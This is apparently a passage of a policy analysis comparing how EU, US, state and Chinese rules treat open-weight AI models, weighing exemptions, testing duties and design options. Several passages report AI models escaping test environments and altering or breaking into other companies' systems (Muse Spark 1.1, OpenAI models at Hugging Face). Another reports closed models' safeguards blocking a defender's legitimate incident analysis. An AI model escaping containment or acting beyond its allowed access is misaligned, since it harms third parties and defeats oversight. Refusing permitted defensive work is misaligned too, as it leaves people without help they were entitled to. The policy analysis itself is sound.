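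Qureshi and colleagues find the Act less clear. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests that the Act can cover biological models, though the annex's wording would also fit a chatbot that handles protein sequences.

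The case for including the downloadable ESM3 is weaker than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They put its training at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the threshold for a general-purpose model. But they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which by the usual estimate gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. On the lower estimate, the open version would fail the Commission's computing test as well as its language test.

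The evidence of danger is also tentative. Qureshi and colleagues base their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgment, without experiments, and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. Even so, the example shows a weakness in the Commission's approach, because a model can help someone make a weapon even if it can't hold a conversation.

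Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

1. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the current Act.
2. It could revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
3. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose.
4. The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

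They consider the first the easiest in the short term and would also like the Commission to update the guidelines. The guidelines partly allow for this, since a model that fails the usual test can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases. Removing the open-source exemption would not help, because ESM3's safety duties depend on the definition of a general-purpose model, and the open version's limits on commercial use would probably disqualify it from the exemption anyway.

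### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wrongly relies on the exemption could now be fined for the missing documents. A downstream firm that never received the documentation it was due can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

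The Commission can also evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce risks, or have it recalled from the market. A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model, because copies would stay in circulation.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of those powers. With so few staff, the AI Office may put dangerous incidents ahead of disputes over whether a licence is open enough.

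The Digital Omnibus didn't change the exemption for open models, the five basic duties, the 10^25 threshold, the designation power or the fines for model developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and stronger powers for the AI Office, but none of them amends that exemption.

The European Commission can change its reading of the exemption without new legislation. As of April 2026, its website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines, which the Commission has promised to review in light of enforcement experience, court rulings and changes in the technology. A revision could tighten or relax the licence conditions and the usage information the Commission expects, but requiring developers to release training data to qualify for the exemption would probably take an amendment to the Act.

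## How the United States and China treat open-weight models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The US exemption for open models is part of a voluntary programme in which the government tests advanced models before release. The White House hasn't published the document that contains it, so the public knows about the exemption only from people who attended briefings.

### The federal review

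The programme began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order describes a process with four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
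2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. It doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, because its threshold depends on what a model can do. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the order doesn't provide for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

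The distinction came in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order and described to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on several people briefed on the meetings, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

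The framework calls for storing the models under review with high security, keeping detailed logs of who uses them, and limiting employees' access. Officials from several offices take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for public release instead of early versions.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the framework's details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework private. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a Wall Street Journal report that developers and the White House may interpret "state of the art" differently, so even participating companies may not agree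 on what the framework covers.

Although any company can decline a voluntary test, an exemption from one may still be valuable because the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

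The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, open or closed. The order didn't require OpenAI to agree, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products. If closed developers can't safely refuse the review, open developers benefit more from their exemption than the word "voluntary" suggests. But the exemption doesn't protect them from export controls, and the framework's assurance covers only models they have already released.

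### Whether open models will stay exempt

Officials qualified the exemption on the same day they described it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 12 August an official told WIRED that the framework would include open models once they reached frontier level. The next day, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said this would reverse, or at least soften, the earlier position.

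Reviewing open models once they reach the frontier would, in practice, reverse their exemption. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so an open model below that level would escape review even without an exemption.

The administration hasn't publicly confirmed the change. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting listed the definition of a covered model among the unanswered questions. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Open-source developers had more reason than most to want it published, because the White House had largely left them out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)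 also lists which models it covers as an unanswered question.

A developer that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights that autumn therefore had no public rule to consult. It could ask the government, but a small company with no contacts there would be at a disadvantage against Google or OpenAI.

### What the exemption asks for in return

The American exemption removes a safety test and affects only the most capable models, whereas Europe's removes paperwork requirements and excludes those models.

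| | EU AI Act | US federal framework, as described in August |
|---|---|---|
| What open developers can skip | Two sets of documentation and an EU representative | Government testing before release |
| Licence condition | Anyone may use, modify and share the model | None known |
| What they must publish | Weights, information on architecture and usage, and a training-data summary | Nothing known beyond the weights |
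| Most capable models | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |

A developer that releases weights under a restrictive licence, without data or a model card, would apparently qualify in the United States. The government would give up its chance to test the model before release and get no information in exchange. It could still test the weights after release, but attackers would have them by then too.

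The exemption makes no difference to the four example releases. Olmo 3.1, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 are too far behind the best models to be covered, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, is a Chinese company with little reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The exemption would matter for an American company that published a model as capable as the leading closed ones.

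It would also be hard to apply, because every model is closed before its release. Whether a model counts as open during the review period depends on its developer's plans. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. An American company could announce a similar plan, skip the review, and then postpone the weights indefinitely. Officials haven't explained publicly how they would treat such a model.

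### The dispute over the exclusion

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing weights is a business decision and shouldn't affect whether a model needs testing. A model can cause harm in ordinary use whether or not its weights are public, so its developer should have to reduce that risk either way. MacCarthy still opposes a general ban on open models.

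MacCarthy's best example is from Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it made the model available, and planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If both versions were capable enough to be covered, the government would review Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could still withdraw, but exempt Muse Spark 1.2, even though Meta couldn't withdraw its weights once they were published.

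Testers can remove an open model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the results also apply to altered versions. This is one reply to the common objection that safety rules for open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This understates the difference, because a company can shut down a fine-tuning service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

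MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail the test. Opponents say that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy answers that most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them through cloud companies such as Amazon, and American law can reach both. Such a ban would probably deter ordinary companies more than determined attackers. Testing models before release would avoid most of this difficulty, because the developer would still have the only copies.

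The independent researcher Burak Oktenli made the opposing case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls one version of a model and decides when customers get it, so reviewers know what they are examining. Once a developer publishes weights, other people combine the model with tools and create thousands of variants. Oktenli thinks a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and would still give users a false sense of government approval.

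Oktenli also argues that mandatory testing would lead to licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and that delays to American open models would help China. Oktenli would prefer to test high-risk systems as people run them, with their tools, permissions and network access.

The point about variants holds for safeguards, and testing finished systems would catch problems that a test of the model alone would miss. But variants usually inherit most of their abilities from the original, so a test showing that the original can break into company networks is still useful after someone adapts the model. Attackers also won't submit their finished systems for testing. The cost argument is weaker for this framework than for a general licensing law, because few companies can train a state-of-the-art model.

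Oktenli doesn't want open developers to stay silent, and would encourage them to provide:

- capability tests that others can repeat
- model hashes, which are short codes that let users confirm they have the same file the developer tested
- information about training and fine-tuning
- the conditions under which they measured any safety claims

Together these would give outsiders much more information than the framework requires, but developers could ignore them. Oktenli also concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with exempting an open model as capable as the closed models under review.

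Signatories of the open-weights letter of 24 July could support testing before release without contradicting the version Microsoft published, although people sometimes cite the letter as support for the exclusion. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, counts Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations among the signatories. They wrote the letter 11 days before the White House described the framework, when the threat was a ban or new restrictions on Chinese models. They urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared datasets, evaluation tools and computing for researchers. They also list rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness.

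MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign, led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, went too far because it not only fended off a ban but also won an exemption from risk reduction. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the framework briefing, though this doesn't show that the meetings decided anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, which is much milder than a ban. Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, sells closed models and would benefit if its open competitors faced the same delays. Nvidia would benefit if they avoided those delays, because it sells the chips that open models run on. Neither company's interest shows whether mandatory testing is justified.

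### State laws

California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and neither exempts open-weight models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers must publish a report before deploying such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and a summary of their assessments of those risks.

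California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers releasing its weights. Only the security rule makes some allowance for openness. It requires large developers to explain how they protect their unreleased weights, so it doesn't cover weights they have already published.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It has the same computing threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

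All four example releases fall below the threshold in these laws. Even the higher estimate for Kimi K3 is about a sixth of it. The developer of an open model above the threshold would have to make the same disclosures as the developer of a closed one. In California, the developer would have to publish a safety report even if the federal government never tested the model. But these are mainly disclosure laws, and neither gives the state a chance to test a model before release.

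The state laws and the federal framework also leave gaps in incident reporting. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that the state laws don't cover the incident and that the federal framework has no public standard for reporting incidents.

California does make an exception for open licences in a law on a different subject. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users their age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Many versions of the free operating system Linux have no central accounts, and volunteers maintain some of them. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules in a second bill. Slater explains that the revised definition of "operating system provider" excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets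 recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The amendment doesn't apply to AI models, and its wording would make a poor test for them. Olmo 3.1 and gpt-oss-120b would pass easily. Meta could argue that Llama 4 passes too, because its licence lets most people do all three things, whereas the EU rules it out because of its limit on users. A licence is also a better guide to who controls Linux than to who controls an AI model. A volunteer project may have no way to collect users' ages, but a company can still test a model before publishing its weights.

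### A safe harbour for open releases

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes requiring companies to release open models in exchange for a legal benefit. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, who wrote it, want to break the dominance of Chinese developers. They argue that American open releases are one-off events that developers who build on open models can't plan around.

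The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without risking a competition lawsuit. They want to share information about the theft and distillation of their models, for example. Gupta and colleagues would grant this on two conditions:

1. A company that uses the safe harbour must release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
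2. Each of these models must first pass an independent risk evaluation.

This reverses the logic of the federal exclusion. The company would owe an open release as a public benefit, and the test would come before the release. The proposal doesn't let publication replace safety work. But its central condition is about weights, so researchers who need training data would gain less than companies that want a cheap model to build on.

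The schedule and the evaluation could also conflict. If a model fails the evaluation, the company either misses its release date or publishes a weaker model, and evaluators would come under pressure to approve models on time. The result would depend on who appoints the evaluators and whether they test models with the refusals removed. A company could also avoid both conditions by giving up the antitrust protection.

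### American pressure on Chinese open models

While American open models got an exemption, Chinese ones faced threats of sanctions. In late July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of running a large, covert operation to distil American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

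Axios describes several measures that officials have considered:

| Measure | Effect on Chinese open models |
|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Could effectively cut off American access without a licence |
| Conditions on hosting | American companies could host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Security advisory | The government would discourage people from using the models |

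The complaint about distillation has little to do with how open a model is, since a company could distil a competitor's model and keep the result closed. According to Uren, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and the researcher Nathan Lambert both doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Ball's doubts are somewhat more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

None of these measures would remove K3's weights from computers that already have them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The hosting condition comes closest to targeting one, because most companies would have to rent access to a model of K3's size.

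Uren opposes an outright ban on Chinese open models because American companies have good reasons to use them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands and the companies behind the models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that a ban would have ruled out. It ran the model on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

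Some experts told Axios that leaving open models out of the framework could give Chinese developers an edge. They would gain it only over American companies that sell closed models, whose products may have to wait 30 days or more, since American open developers skip the same review. Including open models in a voluntary framework would do little about K3, because Moonshot could decline to take part. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would also give Washington something to offer Beijing in talks on AI safety.

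### Beijing's possible export limits

China's 2023 generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and require a security assessment for those that could influence public opinion. They don't offer lighter treatment to companies that publish weights. For several years, Chinese companies published weights largely for their own reasons. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". The government also promoted AI as a global public good.

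By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including new open-weight models. Uren expects the period of frequent, highly capable open releases to end, partly because the Chinese government won't be comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But Moonshot released K3's weights that month, and Z.ai later released those of GLM-5.3.

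An export limit would let the state decide whether a model is published. It could delay a dangerous release, which the American exemption doesn't do, but Beijing might also use it to protect Chinese companies' technology. In either case, foreign testers would lose access to the weights. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2, but it would have to test a new Chinese model through the developer's API or ask for permission.

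## Which duties each kind of openness can replace

Europe excuses some open developers from paperwork, and the United States has excused them from a safety test. Whether either exemption makes sense depends on the reason for it. Lawmakers may believe that publication already achieves a duty's purpose, or they may want more open models. A third reason, which comes up mostly with safety duties, is that the developer can't carry out some duties once anyone can download the weights.

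### Three reasons for lifting a duty

Publication makes a duty redundant only if it gives the right people the information the duty would provide, early enough for them to act on it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that policymakers should judge each component separately. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. The training data would show whether the car's model was trained on enough night scenes and enough people with disabilities. With the weights, experts could study how the model makes its decisions. But investigators would need the car's logs to learn whether it failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late. Frameworks for open software rarely, if ever, include such records, so a developer could publish every part of a model and still leave investigators without the logs.

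Some duties become impossible to meet after release. According to Nobel and colleagues, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required monitoring and other work that developers of leading open-weight models couldn't do, because they can't update every copy or prevent misuse. A duty that nobody can meet amounts to a ban on publishing. But the developer chose to publish knowing what it would no longer be able to do, which is a reason to replace the duty with one it can meet rather than drop it.

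The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach, according to Özcan and colleagues. Because developers can't easily watch for misuse of open-weight models, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. A developer can still monitor its own hosted service and pass on incident reports it receives.

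The public-benefit argument could in principle justify lifting any duty, because its supporters can accept that something is lost and still think open models are worth it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, gives the example of protecting billions of devices against phishing and break-ins. A $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model can't provide protection on that scale, so free models that run locally may be the only affordable defence.

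Even lawmakers who accept this should ask whether the concession will persuade anyone to publish who otherwise wouldn't. They should also consider other ways to encourage open models, such as paying for a small developer's safety test. Waiving the test instead would give the public the benefit of the model but also expose it to an unknown risk. Governments can waive a fee or a duplicate form without creating that risk.

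| Reason | What it could lift | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Publication already supplies the information | Documentation duties and most of the data summary, if the release includes the matching parts | Testing before release, monitoring, incident reporting |
| The developer can't do it after release | Watching private copies, updating or recalling them, keeping published weights secret | Whatever the developer can do before release or on its own service |
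| Open models benefit the public | Fees, a local representative, duplicate filings | Tests for severe harm, unless someone else runs them |

### Duties and components

The next table shows how far publishing each component in full makes each duty redundant. "Code" means the code for both training and running the model.

| Duty | Weights | Data | Code | Documentation | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
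| Technical documentation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Replaced, if complete | No |
| Information for downstream firms | Partly | Partly | Partly | Replaced, if complete | Partly |
| Data summary | No | Partly | Partly | Replaced, if complete | No |
| Risk testing before release | No | No | No | No | No |
| Securing the weights | Only after release | No | No | No | No |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | No | No | No | No | No |

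Regulators use technical documentation to learn how the developer built and tested the model. The weights show the model's size and architecture, the training data shows what it learned from, and the training code shows the method and settings. A regulator with all three still could not work out how much energy the developer used or what its internal tests found. Published documentation can replace the duty completely if it covers everything the regulator would have received, and the exemption then only spares the developer from filing a second copy. The licence contains nothing about how the developer built the model.

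A company that builds on a model gains more from openness than a regulator does. The company can try the weights on its own task, which is often more useful than reading a description. It can use the code for running the model to see how to fit the model into a product. With the training data, a hospital could check whether the model had trained on medical text in its patients' language. The licence sets out what the company may do with the model. But the company still needs documentation, because none of these reveals the weaknesses the developer has already found.

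Model weights can replace almost none of the data summary. Someone can test whether a model has memorised a particular text but can't turn such tests into a list of sources. The full dataset contains far more detail than the summary, though a novelist looking for a pirated copy of their book would need a search tool to use it. The dataset also doesn't show what the developer deleted or how it handled requests to opt out. The code that collected and filtered the data may show both, so data and code together replace nearly all of the summary. A thorough datasheet could also replace it. A licence for the model reveals nothing about the data sources. Even so, lawmakers would gain little by lifting this duty for fully open developers, because those developers already have the information and most readers will find a few pages easier to use than a dataset.

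The duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, because a company can't guard a file that anyone can download. Until then, the duty matters at least as much as it does for a closed model. If someone steals the weights during testing, the developer can no longer respond to the test results by withholding the model. Publishing the data, code, documentation or licence doesn't protect the weights before release.

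The duty to monitor and report incidents concerns what happens when people use a model, which no component of a release records. The cause of an incident may also lie outside the model. In July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt, or standing instructions, that it adds to each message users send its chatbot Grok. xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", as Nobel and colleagues recount. Someone with only the weights could not have traced this to the prompt. Weights, data and code can help people investigate an incident they know about, and documentation may describe a known weakness behind it, but somebody still has to report it. A developer can't report what people do with private copies, so lawmakers can narrow this duty for open models, but they shouldn't remove it.

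### Testing before release

Open-source supporters are more likely to dispute the row on testing than any other. A developer that publishes a test report doesn't need a separate duty to disclose the result, but it has to run the test before it can write the report. Outsiders can't reliably tell what the finished model can do from its data and code, and they can't tell at all from its licence. They can find out from the weights, but only once attackers have the weights too.

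There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws developers miss. Nobel and colleagues write that open data often exposes flaws that internal teams overlook or ignore, such as the abuse images in public image datasets. Developers' own safety work also goes wrong, as OpenAI's did when its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. A law that relied entirely on developers' own tests would therefore be weak.

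This is a good argument for having more people test a model, but they can do that before release, while the developer can still withhold it. Özcan and colleagues suggest verified access for some models, which would let only researchers with checked credentials download the weights. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way. Verified access would exclude some good testers, and a leak would defeat its purpose.

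Timing matters less for ordinary faults. If outsiders find that a model invents citations, the developer can publish a better version and many users will switch, so a law can reasonably leave finding such faults to people who download the weights. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker will keep the dangerous version. Well-meaning users may keep it too because, as Nobel and colleagues point out, the developer has no practical way to warn them all.

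Outside testing of one open model can also shorten the testing of the next. For years, outsiders have been able to study much stronger models than Ai2's tiny Olmicro models, so a full test of Olmicro for weapons risks would probably waste Ai2's money. But a closed model with the same limited abilities would deserve the same relief, so Olmicro's own openness isn't the reason for it.

### The four releases

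The next table applies the component table to the four example releases and adds the relief each would likely get under the EU's rules. The duty to secure the weights no longer applies to any of them.

| Duty | Olmo 3.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Nearly replaced | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Information for downstream firms | Nearly replaced | Mostly replaced | Partly | Partly |
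| Data summary | Nearly replaced | No | No | No |
| Risk testing before release | No | No | No | No |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | No | No | No | No |
| **Likely relief in the EU** | **Three duties** | **Three duties** | **None** | **None** |

The EU's treatment of Olmo 3.1 is appropriate. Ai2 has already published most of what the waived documentation would contain, and the data summary it must still provide should be easy to write.

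OpenAI gets more relief for gpt-oss-120b than its release justifies. Regulators lose the right to a standing file on how OpenAI trained the model, and they can't reconstruct one from the weights and the model card. OpenAI tested the model for dangerous abilities before release, and Özcan and colleagues note that it delayed the release over safety concerns. A testing duty would require the same, but OpenAI acted voluntarily and by its own rules.

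Kimi K3 doesn't qualify for lighter duties because of its revenue clause, although Moonshot's technical report reveals more about training than OpenAI's card does. If Moonshot dropped the clause, it could get the same relief as OpenAI without disclosing anything new. Llama 4's licence limits outside scrutiny more than Kimi K3's clause does, because it excludes European auditors.

The American framework, as officials described it in August, excuses open developers from testing before release, which no component can replace.

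### Rival designs for an exemption

Lawmakers could choose among at least five designs.

| Design | Which examples qualify | How a developer could game it | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any open weights | All four | Publish the file with almost no information, or promise weights and delay them | Almost none |
| Weights, data and code | Olmo 3.1 | Leave awkward material out of the published data | High, or impossible if it builds on another company's model |
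| A composite score | Olmo 3.1, and perhaps gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K3 | Collect the cheapest points | Moderate, mostly writing |
| Tested capability | Any that test below the danger level | Choose easy tests, or test with the refusals in place | Low for weak models, high near the threshold |
| Duties that follow control | None is exempt from everything | Divide the work so that no company seems responsible | Testing and documentation before release, little afterwards |

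Exempting every open-weight model is the simplest rule, and a small developer could apply it without a lawyer. But it would treat Ai2, which also publishes its training data and code, the same as a company that releases weights with no documentation. Lawmakers could defend the exemption only as a way to get more open models, because weights alone replace little of what the duties require.

Requiring data and code as well is the best condition for lifting documentation duties, because only developers who publish most of what a regulator would ask for would qualify. A dishonest developer could still remove pirated books from the published dataset and call the rest complete, and few outsiders could afford the retraining that might reveal the omission. The rule would also exclude small companies that fine-tune another developer's open-weight model, since they don't have the original training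 data to publish. It would be a poor basis for lifting safety duties, because attackers can misuse a fully open model as easily as an open-weight one.

Under a composite score, a company that keeps its training data secret could earn enough points from papers and model cards to avoid a duty about data. Small developers without the staff to write those papers would find the same points harder to earn.

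Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely available. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but still has clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads to vetted researchers and let others use it in a sandbox, without access to the weights. Lawmakers could use similar tiers to decide which safety duties apply, although the proposal itself is about how openly developers should release models.

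This would only work if everyone used the same thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. But there was no common test to determine whether it was. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods. A shared test should also apply to foreign developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues for managing the risk from Chinese models by putting them through the same mandatory safety testing as any other model.

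Capability tiers could cost most small developers little if a short screening test were enough for clearly weak models. Near the threshold, a developer would need to run something like OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, which few small companies could afford. A public institute could run that test for them. This would also make cheating harder, because the institute would choose the questions and remove the model's refusals itself.

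### Duties that follow control

The fifth design drops the idea of a single exemption. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, divides the duties among everyone who handles an open-weight model, according to what each can still change:

- Model creators answer for testing and for the decision to release.
- Distributors such as Hugging Face answer for showing where a model came from and whether the file is intact.
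- Product builders answer for what the system can reach and do. For example, they decide whether an AI agent can delete an article without a person's approval.
- Users answer for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, compares this with road safety. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. Slater similarly argues that duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control".

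Stout adds that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to stop misuse, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that hosts Kimi K3 for paying customers could look for similar signs of misuse, even though Moonshot can't see those customers. Nobody can monitor people who run a model on their own computers this way, so this design still depends on the creator's tests before release.

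The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, offers a precedent. Slater explains that it largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for certain "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use but aren't their manufacturers. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but they don't face the Act's fines.

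Part of this precedent would carry over well to AI. Ai2 is more like a steward than a manufacturer, and it could reasonably be required to keep a safety policy and report serious incidents without taking on the full duties of a large company. OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot are commercial developers, so the precedent is a weaker argument for lightening their duties.

The comparison is also weaker for dangerous abilities than for software flaws. When someone privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Site owners want to install the fix, but an attacker has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer one. The Act therefore supports lighter duties after release but offers little support for skipping a test beforehand.

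Dividing duties also gives companies a way to avoid them. A large developer could publish its weights through a small foundation and leave the foundation responsible for testing. A product builder could blame the model, while the model's creator blamed the builder's settings. Nobel and colleagues warn that openness can blur responsibility in this way. For example, if a model trained on public datasets discriminates against people, it is hard to say who is to blame. A law could reduce the problem by giving the testing duty to whoever trained the model and approved its release, regardless of who uploads the weights.

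### Compute or capability as the cut-off

Lawmakers also have to decide which models need a full safety test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that the amount of computing used in training was then the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with their capabilities and risks. Developers can also estimate it before training begins.

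A later disclosure by Anthropic is a reason not to rely on training compute alone. In December 2026, the company stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, counting training after the pretraining stage. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, quotes its statement that many used "considerably less". California's and New York's laws apply only above 10^26, so they may miss several leading models, though they could still cover the strongest ones. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more.

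Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion. It performed nearly as well as the best closed models but probably used less than a fifth of the computing power that would bring it under the state laws.

A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed a fixed computing threshold of this kind by the end of 2028. Fully testing each one would strain a regulator with a few dozen staff.

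OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but says loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Loss alone would therefore be a poor test for an open release.

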